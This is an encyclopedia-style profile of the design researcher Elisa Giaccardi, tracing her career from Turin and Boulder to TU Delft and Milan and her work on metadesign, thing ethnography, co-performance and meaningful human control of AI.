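# Elisa Giaccardi: career and work of a design researcher at TU Delft and the Politecnico di Milano

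## What did Elisa Giaccardi study, and where did she work before Delft?

Elisa Giaccardi is an Italian design researcher who studies how people and digital things act together. She trained in the humanities and interactive art, and worked at a computing research centre in Boulder, Colorado, and at a university in Madrid. She became a full professor at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in 2012 and has been full professor of design at the Politecnico di Milano since 2024. In *Prof. dr. Giaccardi, E*, TU Delft divides her research into early work on metadesign and later work on more-than-human design. Metadesign means designing systems that users can keep designing as they use them. More-than-human design treats machines, and more recently other species, as participants and not only as tools or resources.

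Most of the dates below come from TU Delft. Leonardo's *Elisa Giaccardi*, an author profile from the art-and-science journal, is the source for the Turin fellowship. LNVH's *Dr. Elisa Giaccardi*, an entry in the listings of the Dutch network of women professors, gives the month she started at Delft, and the Design Intelligences Institute's *Elisa Giaccardi* gives her present post in Milan.

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
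|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MA, School of Humanities and Philosophy | University of Turin |
| 1998–2000 | Research fellow, School of Communication Sciences | University of Turin |
| 2003 | PhD, School of Computing | University of Plymouth |
| 2004–2009 | Researcher, Center for LifeLong Learning & Design | University of Colorado Boulder |
| 2009–2012 | Associate professor | Universidad Carlos III de Madrid |
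| From September 2012 | Full professor in the industrial design faculty | TU Delft |
| 2018–2020 | Visiting professor at the design institute | Umeå University, Sweden |
| Since 2024 | Full professor of design | Politecnico di Milano |

Giaccardi made her name in interaction design, the design of how people use and respond to digital products and services. For a thermostat, this includes what it shows, when it beeps and what happens if nobody responds. Interaction designers publish much of their research in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people and computers work together. Human-centred design starts from the needs and intentions of the people who will use a thing; in software it is usually called user-centred design. Research through design produces knowledge by making and trying out designed objects, so a prototype is part of the inquiry as well as its result.

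### Turin and Plymouth

Giaccardi came to computers from the humanities. According to Leonardo, her Turin degree was in the theory and techniques of new media, and she also has a master's degree in mass media and communication from a school in Rome. In 1996, before either her Turin degree or her doctorate, she coordinated a survey on artistic languages and new technologies for the European Parliament's culture committee.

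Giaccardi did her doctorate at Plymouth, in CAiiA-STAR, a programme in interactive art that the artist Roy Ascott directed inside a school of computing. Her thesis, *Principles of Metadesign* (Giaccardi, 2003), submitted that August, lists Ascott, Chris Speed and Peter Jagodzinski as supervisors and Gerhard Fischer, a computer scientist at Boulder, as external adviser. Speed became a regular co-author during her Delft years. A scholarship called "Ideas for the Future" paid for the last stage of her research. The thesis attributes the award to the committee of the Prix Italgas, while Politecnico di Milano attributes it to the Fondazione ENI Enrico Mattei.

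Biographies of Giaccardi differ on the field of her doctorate. LAb[au]'s *Elisa Giaccardi*, a profile by a Brussels architecture studio, gives the field as interactive arts, while others give it as interaction design. The thesis's title page mentions neither field, but lists the degree of Doctor of Philosophy, the CAiiA-STAR programme, the School of Computing and the Faculty of Technology. Both labels partly fit the thesis, since its cases are works of art and its conclusions are principles for designers.

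Since the 1980s, people in graphic design, software engineering, architecture and telecommunication art had used the word "metadesign", not always for the same thing. Giaccardi began by denying that it was an established method, then sorted its uses by etymology. The prefix *meta-* can mean behind, with or between, and she matched each sense to a task. "Behind" corresponds to designing design, in which the designer works on the processes that will produce objects instead of on a finished object. "With" corresponds to designing together, in which the people who will live with a design help make it. "Between" corresponds to designing the in-between, which concerns the relations among participants, including what they perceive and feel of one another.

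Giaccardi's etymology guided her research, though it proved nothing about design and she called it a hypothesis. She thought art had most to teach designers about the in-between, so she turned to Net Art, art made for the internet, and chose three works in which people draw together online. In Olivier Auber's *Générateur Poïétique*, each participant draws in a small area, and the areas together form one constantly changing picture. Andy Deck's *Open Studio* gives everyone the same canvas and drawing tools that react to the speed, direction and curve of the hand's movement, as Giaccardi and Fischer explain in *Creativity and Evolution*. *Gridcosm*, from the online art community SITO Synergy, is slower. Members start from seed images and rework one another's pictures over successive levels.

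She questioned the participants in the summer of 2002 and presented the results at Boulder that September. In *Interactive Art and Meta-Design*, Giaccardi (2002) reports answers from 55 people: 27 from *Générateur Poïétique*, where 64 had taken part over two sessions, 16 from *Open Studio* and 12 from SITO. Each responded to nineteen statements by picking a colour on a scale from "yes, absolutely" to "absolutely not", or by choosing "no opinion" or refusing to answer. The method, the *abaque de Régnier*, arranges the colours on a grid of people against statements, which makes both agreement and unusual respondents easy to see. The table gives average values for ten of the statements, in shortened wording; a lower number means stronger agreement.

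| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| I created something different from what I would have made alone | 1.4 |
| I feel satisfied | 1.8 |
| Seeing what others were doing guided my interaction with them | 2.0 |
| I interacted creatively with others | 2.1 |
| The experience matters more than the outcome | 2.1 |
| I was emotionally coupled to other participants | 2.6 |
| I was following a goal | 2.9 |
| Knowing the others beforehand mattered | 3.0 |
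| Chatting guided my interaction with others | 3.4 |
| The outcome is predictable | 3.4 |

Giaccardi classed the last three as negative consensus, a strong term for averages so close to the middle of a five-point scale. Agreement was much firmer on the highest-rated items. People felt that they had made something they could not have made alone, and they had coordinated by watching each other draw.

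Giaccardi asked 41 participants open questions to find out why they took part, and supplemented the answers with unstructured interviews. She found three motives. Some people wanted to relate to others and create with them. Some wanted to explore; one Italian respondent described the goal as building a sandcastle with the other children. Others, more solitary, wanted to produce a picture, concentrated on the drawing and felt cut off from everybody else. Giaccardi also classified the chat messages using the linguist Roman Jakobson's functions of language. In *Générateur Poïétique*, 57 per cent expressed the writer's feelings and 29 per cent addressed or prompted another person. In *Open Studio*, 61 per cent expressed feelings and 17 per cent were about the system or the drawing. Hardly anyone used chat to organise the work.

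She concluded that emotion and the sense of an open, unpredictable environment drive people to create together. The open answers support this better than the colour scale, on which respondents were split over whether they had felt emotionally coupled to anyone. She listed the small number of respondents, the many regulars among them and the summer season as weaknesses. Everyone in the sample had also chosen to spend time on an online art project, so the study describes enthusiasts. She next made the long leap from these enthusiasts to people who must use software at work.

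### Boulder and the metadesign framework

Giaccardi had spent part of her doctorate as a visiting researcher at Fischer's Center for LifeLong Learning & Design (L3D). She returned in 2004 and stayed until 2009. Sources give different job titles for this period: postdoctoral researcher according to TU Delft, visiting research scientist on L3D's staff list, research fellow in the Brussels profile, and senior research scientist in the account of herself she wrote for TU Delft (2012). Several of these may be right, since she could have been promoted during those five years.

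Her main work from this period was a framework for metadesign, which she wrote with Fischer. It drew on work Fischer had already published with colleagues at Boulder and on Giaccardi's thesis, which supplied the art cases and the three tasks. *Meta-Design* (Fischer and Giaccardi, 2004) begins by distinguishing design time, when developers build a system for a world they can only imagine, from use time, when people work with it in the world they actually have. However carefully developers ask around beforehand, they cannot anticipate everything, and sooner or later users find that the program cannot do what the job now requires. Fischer and Giaccardi see this as the moment when users learn something the developers could not have known, and they want systems that let users act on it, whereas most software leaves them to report the fault or put up with it.

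Fischer and Giaccardi use the computer game SimCity as an example of a system whose users cannot change what its developers decided at design time. A player who wants less crime has to build more police stations and cannot try better social services instead. Fischer and Giaccardi find the game good for entertainment but inadequate for planning a real town.

They propose underdesign as a remedy. Developers build an environment in which the people who have the problem can make the solution themselves, which is a different and often larger job than designing the solution. This distinguishes metadesign from related approaches. On their account, user-centred design mostly has users react to what designers propose. Participatory design brings users in as co-designers but concentrates on the time before the system goes into service. Metadesign keeps the system open to change for as long as anyone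 uses it.

An unfinished system that everybody may alter could easily turn into a mess. To prevent that, Fischer and Giaccardi rely on a cycle that Fischer had worked out earlier with a colleague, Ostwald:

1. **Seeding.** Developers and future users put together an initial stock of domain knowledge. They make it as complete as they can, but build it to change.
2. **Evolutionary growth.** The developers withdraw, and users add to the seed as they solve their own problems. Because they are busy with the task in hand, nobody takes much care to fit the additions together.
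3. **Reseeding.** When the clutter starts to hinder the work, the developers come back. Together with the users, who alone can judge what has proved useful, they sort and generalise the additions and build them into a new seed, from which growth starts again.

Open source software often develops in this way, with patches piling up until somebody has to produce a new major version that absorbs them.

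Giaccardi's three tasks reappear in the framework in engineering terms. Designing design now means building a technical infrastructure that can evolve. Designing together means organising work and learning so that users can become contributors. Designing the in-between means creating a social setting in which users can relate to one another and find some reward for their effort. The Net Art study also influenced the framework, through a technique that Fischer and Giaccardi call emotional seeding, in which the system shows participants' mood and activity on screen, without words, so that others can respond to them.

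Fischer and Giaccardi discuss whether people want to design their own tools. They quote a student of theirs who thought not, and who held that we live in a consumer society because we like it that way. They concede much of the point. In L3D's own studies, few users of complex programs were willing to learn the features for modifying them. Fischer and Giaccardi respond with a rough equation, utility = value / effort, in which people decide whether something is worth doing by weighing its perceived value against its perceived effort. Developers can reduce the effort at use time by putting in more of their own at design time. Fischer and Giaccardi argue that value matters even more, since almost everybody learns to drive even though it is hard.

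That reply is fair when people work on their own projects, but in an office the employer may get the benefit of the employee's effort. Giaccardi and Fischer later listed the question of who benefits and who does the work among the obstacles to metadesign, along with resistance to change, premature standards and legacy systems. Somebody also has to maintain every modification, and Fischer and Giaccardi cite the software company SAP's advice that customers return to the standard version wherever possible when they upgrade.

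In 2004 Fischer, Giaccardi and three co-authors also published a short manifesto in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, in which they presented metadesign as a programme for end-user development, the practice of letting people who are not professional programmers adapt their own software. In a longer article, *Beyond binary choices* (2005), Fischer, Giaccardi and colleagues set out to integrate individual and social creativity instead of choosing between them.

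### The Silence of the Lands

Giaccardi tried the framework outside the office with a project on sound. *The Silence of the Land Project* (Giaccardi, Eden and Fischer, 2006) describes it as a virtual museum of natural quiet, in which local people make the collection and decide what it means. An earlier talk, *The Silence of the Lands* (Giaccardi, Eden and Sabena, 2005), explicitly presents the project as metadesign. Quiet suits the theory because no designer can specify it in advance. Residents will disagree about whether a distant road spoils a meadow, and the project uses recorded sounds as "conversation pieces" to help them discuss it.

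*Silence of the Lands*, a December 2005 notice on the digital-art site Rhizome, describes the plan. Participants walk around with a handheld computer and record the sounds they hear, and the system links each recording to the person who collected it and to a position on the map. On a website, they then arrange their recordings into a personal soundscape and describe them. Finally, they meet at an interactive installation, where they handle physical objects to turn everybody's recordings into one ideal soundscape.

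In the framework's terms, the recorder, the database and the map are the seed, and the recordings and descriptions are its evolutionary growth. The joint session comes closest to reseeding because it turns scattered contributions into something shared, but full reseeding would also bring the developers back to rework the system itself.

L3D opened the website to the public in 2007, showed the project at the Sonic Arts Expo and ran a pilot in Boulder. Giaccardi presented first impressions that September with Deborah Matlock and Jennelle Freeston, and a student summarised the talk on a course website, University of Colorado Boulder's *Silence of the Lands*. Twenty participants carried "sound cameras" for a little over a month, uploaded their recordings, rated how pleasant each sound was on a colour chart, and added notes. Many were very satisfied and found that listening attentively made them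 appreciate their surroundings more. A man in the audience thought the method could help transport boards, which in his view judged the noise of new highway lanes by an arbitrary decibel level that had little to do with how residents felt.

This evidence is thin because there were few volunteers, a disproportionate number of them were women, and the team had not yet analysed the recordings. The pilot does suggest that people will happily supply content and say how they feel about it. Metadesign is also supposed to result in users changing the system, but the student's summary doesn't describe any participant doing so.

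The project continued through publications and fieldwork. In *The Social Production of Heritage through Cross-media Interaction*, Giaccardi and Palen (2008) argued that people produce heritage together, in a particular place, and that combined media can support them. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists $75,000 for 2008 to 2011 to use the sound cameras in public environmental education. The partners included the university's natural history museum and the city's parks department. Giaccardi had been in Spain for two years when the grant ended.

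### Madrid

Giaccardi was an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science and the Institute for Culture and Technology at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, where she worked with the computer scientists Paloma Díaz and Ignacio Aedo. Her post was part of the university's Digital Living Initiative. Politecnico di Milano lists the initiative among the interdisciplinary research and teaching programmes that she "co-founded and contributed to", without specifying her role in it.

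The more visible result of these years is the edited book *Heritage and Social Media*, in which Giaccardi (2012) argues that social media change how people understand and experience heritage, as well as giving museums another channel. In her view, a participatory culture, in which people can easily record, share and comment, lets individuals and communities produce much of the meaning and value of heritage themselves, often outside any institution. The contributors include Neil Silberman and Margaret Purser on collective memory, Sophia B. Liu on the grassroots curation of the Bhopal disaster, and Giaccardi's former supervisor Speed.

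One part of *Heritage and Social Media* deals with sense of place. The description of that part uses almost the same words about engaging with the people, interpretations and values of a territory that Giaccardi, Eden and Fischer had used in 2006 for the museum of quiet. The book extends the Boulder argument from one town's soundscape to heritage in general. Laurajane Smith, a heritage scholar at the Australian National University, praised Giaccardi's volume for getting beyond discussions of "how to archive the past". Her praise was a publisher's endorsement, not a review, but it does identify how the book differs from work on digitising collections. Giaccardi was more interested in the present than the past. In her account for TU Delft, she called heritage a lens for seeing how social media change the way people make meaning together. She wrote that when she was new to Delft, where her chair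 in Interactive Media Design began in September 2012.

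## What did she and the Connected Everyday Lab do at Delft?

Giaccardi's chair was a full-time post in the Faculty of Industrial Design Engineering. She also held a Delft Technology Fellowship, an award for leading women scientists. TU Delft's online-course biography of her dates the fellowship to 2012–2016, but her book chapter *Casting Things as Partners in Design* (Giaccardi, 2020) gives 2012–2017.

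The chair's name changed at least twice. It was still Interactive Media Design in September 2017, but by October 2020 her speaker biography for a conference in Siena listed it as Interaction Design. TU Delft later listed her as professor of Post-industrial Design, a title she had already used as a visiting professor at Umeå. The title fits her argument that digital products connect and learn, and so take part in design in a way that earlier industrial products could not.

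Giaccardi also headed a section of the Department of Industrial Design from 2014 to 2018. From 2019 to 2022 she directed the master's programme Design for Interaction and began revising it. She chaired the university's doctoral education committee from 2018 to 2020, while helping to set up AiTech, a university programme on artificial intelligence.

### The Connected Everyday Lab

Giaccardi called her inaugural lecture "Connected Everyday", almost the same name as her research group, the Connected Everyday Lab. The speakers at the accompanying symposium, described on TU Delft's event page, included Speed as well as Paul Dourish and Ron Wakkary, two professors who study technology in daily life. The lab was running by 2015, when the earliest projects that Giaccardi places there began. She and Marco Rozendaal, an interaction designer in the same faculty, published a short magazine article about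 it, *Connected everyday lab* (Giaccardi and Rozendaal, 2016).

In her 2020 chapter, Giaccardi credits three lab colleagues in particular, Iohanna Nicenboim, Nazli Cila and Lenneke Kuijer. Students did some of the main studies as graduation projects. The lab also had links with industry. The Amsterdam Metropolitan Solutions Institute, where Giaccardi was a principal investigator, lists Philips, Deloitte and Volkswagen among the companies she worked with.

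According to TU Delft's *Connected Everyday Lab*, the lab aimed to help designers work thoughtfully in a world where people, objects and technology are increasingly connected. Its subjects included social robotics, smart materials and the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects that use sensors and network connections to collect and exchange data. In the TU Delft interview *Can things design things?* (2017), Giaccardi explained the starting point using a book on her desk. A designer who thinks only of the reader will miss the bedside table, the desk and the backpack, which also affect how the book gets used. In her view, this mattered little until designers began to connect objects to the internet. For example, anyone who wants to make a smart waste container has to know which people and things surround it before adding a chip.

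In a magazine article also called *Designing the connected everyday*, Giaccardi wanted digital connections to be "commensurate" with what people already do in the physical world. To design such connections, the lab needed to know what people do with their things, including what they would never think to tell an interviewer.

### Thing ethnography

Ethnographers learn how people live by spending time among them. In thing ethnography, researchers pick an ordinary activity, attach cameras or sensors to the objects it depends on, and leave people to get on with their day. The equipment records automatically, so nobody decides at the time what to capture. Afterwards the researchers put the records in chronological order and look for movements and habits. Over the years, the lab's projects used group analysis, invented characters, actors and machine learning to interpret this material.

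The method came out of ThingTank, a project with funding from the Skoltech Institute in Moscow. *Things Making Things* (Giaccardi, Speed and Rubens, 2014) describes it as a project in which non-humans write shared futures with humans. The first trial concerned tea and coffee. *Thing-Centered Narratives* (Cila, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2015) reports the fieldwork, for which the team chose a kettle, a fridge and a cup in each of five households. Two participants lived alone, two had a flatmate and one was a mother with a toddler.

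Each household had three Autographers for two days. These small clip-on cameras take a picture when a built-in sensor registers, for instance, movement or a change of temperature. On the first day the cameras were on the kettle, the cup and the fridge. On the second, the researchers moved the fridge's camera to the person. They collected more than 3,000 photographs, arranged them in a timeline for each user and interviewed the participants about their routines.

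Chang, Giaccardi and colleagues (2017), in *Interview with Things*, recall the finding that people made phone calls or did push-ups while the kettle boiled. The kettle creates empty time that people feel they have to fill. Few would mention this if asked how they make tea, but it matters to a designer because a faster kettle would take that time away.

An observer in the kitchen could also have noticed the push-ups, though their presence might have discouraged people from doing them. To protect privacy, the researchers asked people to switch the cameras on only when preparing or drinking tea or coffee, so the photographs show little of what happens around a kettle at other times. A study of five households over two days can suggest a pattern to a designer but cannot show how common it is.

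Giaccardi, Cila, Speed and the anthropologist Melissa Caldwell of the University of California, Santa Cruz, used this work to make a general case for the method. In *Thing Ethnography* (2016), they argue that it reveals relationships among people, objects and practices that would be difficult to reach through traditional observation and interviews alone. In a companion chapter, *Things as Co-Ethnographers* (2016), they treat the objects as fellow researchers.

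Cila and colleagues also tried out "object personas". Designers often invent a typical user, with a name and a history, to guide their work. In a session of two and a half hours, two people with design training instead invented characters for the kettles, cups and fridges in the photographs. One kettle, pictured in front of a rubbish bin, became a character that feared replacement and wished it could heat water to different temperatures. Another resented boiling far more water than anyone used, which led to the idea of a kettle that shows how much is needed. The second complaint reflected a real habit that a designer could address, but the exercise produced it in the same way as the invented fear of the bin. The team did not assess the quality of the ideas.

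### Scooters in Taipei

Wen-Wei Chang, a student at the National Taiwan University of Science and Technology, used the method outdoors, supervised jointly by Giaccardi, Lin-Lin Chen and Rung-Huei Liang. In Taiwan, people use scooters for shopping, deliveries and picking up their children. Chang and colleagues thought designers of smart vehicles paid too much attention to energy and efficiency and too little to these uses.

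Six riders took part for three days with their own scooters. They were a plumber, a housewife, a student, an insurance agent, a motorcycle enthusiast and an office worker. A camera on the handlebar faced the rider and took a photograph every ten seconds, while a smartphone recorded the route. Chang and colleagues then hired six professional actors and gave each of them photographs, route maps, a ten-minute video from the scooter's position, a log of events, and a portfolio with the scooter's age and history, all for one scooter. Each actor prepared for about half an hour, then answered questions as the scooter. The interviews lasted about two hours and covered the scooter's relations with other things and people, its duties and its dreams.

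The actors took to it easily. One, speaking as a scooter, divided things into those that don't move, those that move by themselves, such as people and street dogs, and those that others move, such as cars. Another called the helmet a teammate because both wanted a safe ride, and a third called the rider's phone an "annoying newbie". An actor playing a second-hand scooter that now carried loads for its owner's work described its change from servant to working partner. An actor playing a small scooter said its mission was to bring the rider and his girlfriend closer. Giaccardi emphasizes this last point because a scooter's designer regards two or three people on a small seat as misuse, while couples and families value the closeness.

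Chang exhibited three speculative accessories in Taipei in 2017. One used heat from the exhaust to warm a lunch during the ride, and another gave the engine a sound to suit the rider's style. The third was about closeness, and included a dial that recommended the speed at which the rider would meet more red lights, so that hard braking would press the passengers together.

Chang and colleagues say they wanted rich ideas more than reliable or representative results, and the study should be judged on those terms. The riders could probably have explained in an ordinary interview why they carry passengers. They seem less likely to have complained about their own phones on the scooter's behalf, and the actors were most useful to a designer for remarks like that.

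### Whose point of view?

The obvious objection is that a scooter has no point of view. People placed the camera, edited the video, wrote the questions and supplied the answers. Cila and colleagues had conceded much of this in the kitchen study, where they wrote that they described the lives of objects from their own perspective as researchers because a person and an object cannot share a mental state.

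In *Casting Things as Partners in Design*, Giaccardi replies that the question is one of method: what can designers learn by working from an object's position, whether or not things have intentions? In her account, patterns emerge when people bring their questions to the data from the object. Her definition of a "thing" makes this easier to accept. In the 2017 interview, she described a thing as a product together with the people around it and the way they use it. A stolen smartphone is the same hardware, but it is a different thing for the thief. A "thing perspective" in this sense is a view of a set of relationships, and it doesn't require the phone to have a mind.

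Giaccardi's chapter describes three projects that tried the method, and she writes that one of them largely failed. Tal Amram, a Delft student, gave Wi-Fi sensors to people who make things at home as a hobby, hoping that the data would suggest new projects. A couple of them learned something useful about cooking smells or about noisy shoes late at night. Most just wanted to automate something, such as opening the curtains at sunrise. One participant saw that the temperature of a shoe cabinet kept a constant relation to the room's, decided that this meant people were present, and could see no other meaning in it.

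The results improved when the participants swapped data. One participant saw the steady temperature in another's shoe cabinet and proposed a terrarium for farming reptiles for leather. The idea came from a new person looking at the same sensor readings. This supports Giaccardi's case for collecting such data, but it also supports the objection that people supply the interpretation.

Her language often goes beyond a claim about method. She writes that "things make things too" and calls them partners rather than collaborators because they may challenge people's initial goals. The three projects show that data from objects can surprise designers and give them better questions, but not that the objects themselves question anything.

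### Resourceful Ageing

The chapter's remaining project, Resourceful Ageing, is the strongest evidence for the method. It ran from June 2016 to June 2018, with Delft, two other Dutch universities and Philips as partners. Giaccardi and her colleagues thought that products for older people usually assume frailty, and they wanted to design for the ways people already cope. One participant in their fieldwork used a magnet to keep together small objects that she could not pick up from a flat table. Others had used tape to turn a broom into a spider killer, or put a newspaper in a daughter's mailbox to let her know that all was well.

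Five households of people aged 65 to 78 took part. The team fitted sensors to eight objects in each household, including doors, fridges, chairs and remote controls, but it gave a total of thirty-two objects, which would mean four homes. Over two months it collected usable amounts of data from three of the homes. An algorithm then calculated how likely somebody was to handle each object at a given time of day, and which objects people tended to handle together.

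Nearly a year later, the researchers took the patterns back to the participants. A fridge that nobody opened around dinner time meant a meal at a daughter's house or something from the microwave. A fridge and a remote control used together in the morning meant breakfast in front of the television with the grandchildren. People were a little embarrassed about habits they thought odd, but they said more when they could see the pattern. The interviewers could not have learned from the algorithm alone why the fridge stayed shut, but they could use its output to ask a precise question about dinner. They also discovered some things without the data, such as a trick for getting the coin out of a shopping trolley with weak fingers.

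The team had hoped that machine learning would find unusual uses by itself. After technical limitations and trouble coordinating the work, it used the algorithms differently, in a prototype called Connected Resources, a family of small sensors and actuators that older people can combine as they like. The devices learn from these combinations. In the team's example, a woman with mild hearing loss who is waiting for a delivery puts one device where it can detect sound, and another lights up beside her. Giaccardi and Nicenboim produced a book about the project, *Resourceful Ageing*.

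### Co-performance

Unlike a kettle with a camera on it, a thermostat acts when nobody is near it. Giaccardi developed a theory for such devices with Kuijer, who had by then moved to Eindhoven University of Technology. *Co-performance* (Kuijer and Giaccardi, 2018) starts from theories of practice, a branch of social theory. A practice such as cooking is a shared idea of how to do something properly, and it survives because people keep doing it. Every occasion differs a little, and the shared idea changes if enough people repeat a variation, which is how microwaved dinners became acceptable.

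Practice theorists usually treat people as the only performers of a practice and objects as their resources. Kuijer and Giaccardi argue that this no longer suits devices that sense, compute and act. In their concept of co-performance, such devices carry out everyday practices alongside people. On this view, designers should look at what people and devices can each do, and at how dividing the work between them changes the practice.

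Their example is a century of home heating in Britain. With a coal fire, somebody had to decide that the room was cold and fetch the coal. The fire went out by itself. Gas flows continuously, so people had to remember to turn the heating off. It became possible, and slowly normal, to heat a house while everyone was asleep or out. In 1961, British design guidelines for social housing still assumed that the heating was off at night.

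The programmable thermostat then took over the decision about when to heat. It works from a set schedule and the temperature of the room. If someone leaves a door open, it can only burn more gas, whereas a person might close the door or put on a sweater. Smart thermostats add data on movement, phone location or the weather, but they still rely on assumptions about when people will be home and what they will want, made by designers who have never seen the house. Kuijer and Giaccardi see a growing imbalance of power, because a small number of experts influence what counts as proper heating in a great many homes. People can overrule a thermostat when it gets the heating wrong, but they may also get used to the result, which changes what they consider proper heating.

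Kuijer and Giaccardi conclude that people must judge what is appropriate. A device can be designed around someone's idea of a suitable temperature, but it cannot judge whether heating the house is right when there is an unexpected party or someone is ill. They suggest that designers might let residents decide again when to heat, and leave the machine to manage the fuel supply.

Better sensors will weaken the part of this argument that depends on what sensors can detect. They won't affect the stronger part, which is that heating has a purpose only because people have bodies and preferences. This reliance on people makes the theory less symmetrical than its name suggests. Kuijer and Giaccardi first describe artefacts as "performers of practices in their own right" and a few pages later deny that they can be. The denial fits the rest of the argument better. They also admit that the history is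 partly conjecture, since nobody recorded how families came to leave the gas on overnight, and changes in housing, health policy and energy supply played a part.

### Eleven smart homes

Evert van Beek, also at Delft, applied the theory in homes where people were living with such systems. For *The everyday enactment of interfaces* (2023), van Beek, Giaccardi and colleagues studied eleven Dutch households with heat pumps and some form of automation. In March and April 2022, van Beek visited each for about an hour and a half, filmed a tour of the home, and asked residents to act out their routines and say what had been difficult.

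The automation often conflicted with what residents wanted. In one bedroom, fans started up loudly at night to correct the temperature quickly, and the couple had to press buttons before they could go back to sleep. The same family of six had a boiler that by default heated one batch of water every 24 hours, so they planned showers around the boys' football, were careful with hot water for the dishes, and once sent the youngest into a cold shower.

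Van Beek and colleagues see such episodes as opportunities for residents and buildings to adjust to each other, whereas user-centred designers would treat them as faults to remove. They extend the word "interface", which normally means a screen or control panel, to the new arrangements that people work out. The cases support Kuijer and Giaccardi's point that designers cannot settle in advance what is appropriate. The advice to stop treating conflict as something to remove is harder to accept, because nine of the eleven households were tenants with little power to replace anything, and the family with the shower rota might have preferred a bigger boiler. The study also relies on what one or two adults per home remembered, since van Beek could not stay in their homes until a conflict occurred.

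### Prototypes and materials

Most of the lab's projects were research through design, in which a prototype lets people experience something that does not yet exist. Giaccardi and Pieter Jan Stappers, another Delft professor, wrote about the approach in a 2017 chapter for an online encyclopedia of human-computer interaction. In *Histories and Futures of Research through Design* (2019), Giaccardi argued that data technology was changing the prototype itself. Makers used to finish an object before handing it over, but a connected object keeps changing through the data it exchanges, which blurs the line between using it and taking part in its design. She had made much the same point about software in her earlier work on metadesign.

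She also worked with Elvin Karana, a Delft specialist in how people experience materials. In 2015 they proposed a framework for interaction designers that covers how a material feels, what it means to people, what emotions it arouses and what it leads them to do. In 2020, with Bahareh Barati, they extended this interest to "living artefacts", everyday objects containing organisms that stay alive while people use them. The owner has to keep the organisms alive.

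## What has she said and done about human control of artificial intelligence?

In 2020 Giaccardi and Johan Redström, a design researcher at Umeå University, argued that designers should treat systems that learn and act as participants instead of tools. Around the same time, Giaccardi helped set up AiTech, a Delft programme that aimed to keep people responsible for what such systems do. She also coordinated DCODE, a European network that trained doctoral researchers to design with artificial intelligence.

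### The case against the tool

*Technology and More-Than-Human Design* (Giaccardi and Redström, 2020) starts from Giaccardi's 2019 point that connected products keep changing after people begin to use them. Makers may release new versions daily, so designers can no longer rely on a prototype to find mistakes before production.

In their account, human-centred designers still think of technology as a tool like the hammer in Martin Heidegger's philosophy, which does nothing until somebody picks it up and then works as an extension of the arm. Designers keep to this picture of one person and one device even when millions of people use a service at once.

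A smartwatch looks like a watch and people wear it like one, but it also exchanges data with other products and services, and it may end up serving the insurance industry. The wearer sees little of this because designers want the product to feel effortless.

Giaccardi and Redström describe a paradox. When algorithms do harm, the usual response is to put the human even more firmly at the centre, but designers then concentrate on what one user wants at one moment and hide the rest of the system's activity from that user. Designers also lack methods for anticipating that activity, so they cannot look after the people it affects.

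Giaccardi and Redström conclude that designers should treat systems that learn, act and change as participants in design and use. They argue that calling such systems passive tools hides what they can do. They state that this participation gives technology no rights. Participatory design includes people because of ideas about democracy and human rights, which Giaccardi and Redström do not apply to machines. They do not think that humans matter less, only that humans no longer act and design alone.

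The last step is the most disputable. Hidden activity is a good reason to show people more of what a system does, but a designer could do that without calling the system a participant. "Participant" is a more useful word for systems that learn, because designers cannot fully specify in advance what the systems will do.

### Three shifts

One of three changes Giaccardi and Redström propose to design practice is a shift from "ethical know-what to ethical know-how". Industrial designers learned to ask what an object is, and whether it is useful, simple and honest about its materials. But Facebook is a way to share events with friends, a marketing platform or a tool for gathering data, depending on who is using it. They argue that much of the trouble comes from how these uses interact, so designers need to know how to shape and govern relations among many parties, as well as what the product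 should do for one of them. For the same reason, Giaccardi and Redström call certificates of trustworthiness for connected devices laudable but impractical.

The shift from delegation to co-performance builds on Giaccardi's work with Kuijer. In delegation, the designer decides in advance what a device will do, while in co-performance, people and devices keep adjusting to each other. On Facebook, people make and share posts, the posts lead to other things such as advertisements, and algorithms partly control how a person appears to others. Giaccardi and Redström want designers to give people new "handles" for understanding and adjusting these processes, but they don't describe what a handle would look like.

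The remaining shift is from functionality to responsiveness. Giaccardi and Redström argue that having the fairest machine-learning model or the most explainable algorithm doesn't settle whether a system is ethical. People have to be able to keep negotiating and correcting its behaviour where they use it. Their example is a cash machine, which can dispense notes only if the account holds enough money, so what the machine can do depends on its relation to the account. They don't apply the idea to Facebook here, but doing so would presumably mean judging the news feed partly by whether people can object to what it does and get it changed.

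### AiTech

TU Delft lists Giaccardi as co-founder and faculty coordinator of AiTech from 2018 to 2020. According to TU Delft's *Human control of artificial intelligence*, the programme began when the university's rector asked Inald Lagendijk, a professor of computing, and Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics, how Delft could contribute to a national research programme on the digital society. The two went round the campus and found colleagues using AI in robots, drones and decision software. Most were enthusiastic, but when questioned they were not entirely sure how their systems worked or what an error in the input would do. Giaccardi and Martijn Wisse, a professor of mechanical engineering, then joined the team.

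AiTech had €2 million, half from the university's executive board and half from the faculties, to employ eight postdoctoral researchers for two years. Each divided their time between two faculties and a shared centre. Applicants had to propose a project that would raise awareness of human control, define it in a way they could measure, and lead to a technical application. Lagendijk thought codes of conduct did not adequately address how engineers could achieve control, and hoped for four or five examples of systems with human control built in.

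### Meaningful human control

The programme's central idea came from the debate on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). It means that people should stay in control of an autonomous system and therefore remain morally responsible for what it does. Without such control there may be a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can properly be held responsible.

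In 2018 van den Hoven and Filippo Santoni de Sio, another Delft philosopher, set out two conditions for this kind of control:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature because it moves when the temperature changes and stays put when only the humidity does. In the same way, the system's behaviour should change when the relevant reasons change.
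- **Tracing.** The system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects must be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it and who has a proper moral and technical understanding of it.

These conditions don't specify what an engineer should build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that a development team can work on. The paper began as a preprint and appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2023. Giaccardi is eighth of its thirteen authors and not one of the five co-first authors, so the paper is better evidence of what she was willing to put her name to than of what she devised. The co-first authors include Maria Luce Lupetti, a researcher in Giaccardi's faculty who had written with her in 2019 about robots as citizens. The paper cites Giaccardi and Redström on how the design of a system can overlap with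 its use.

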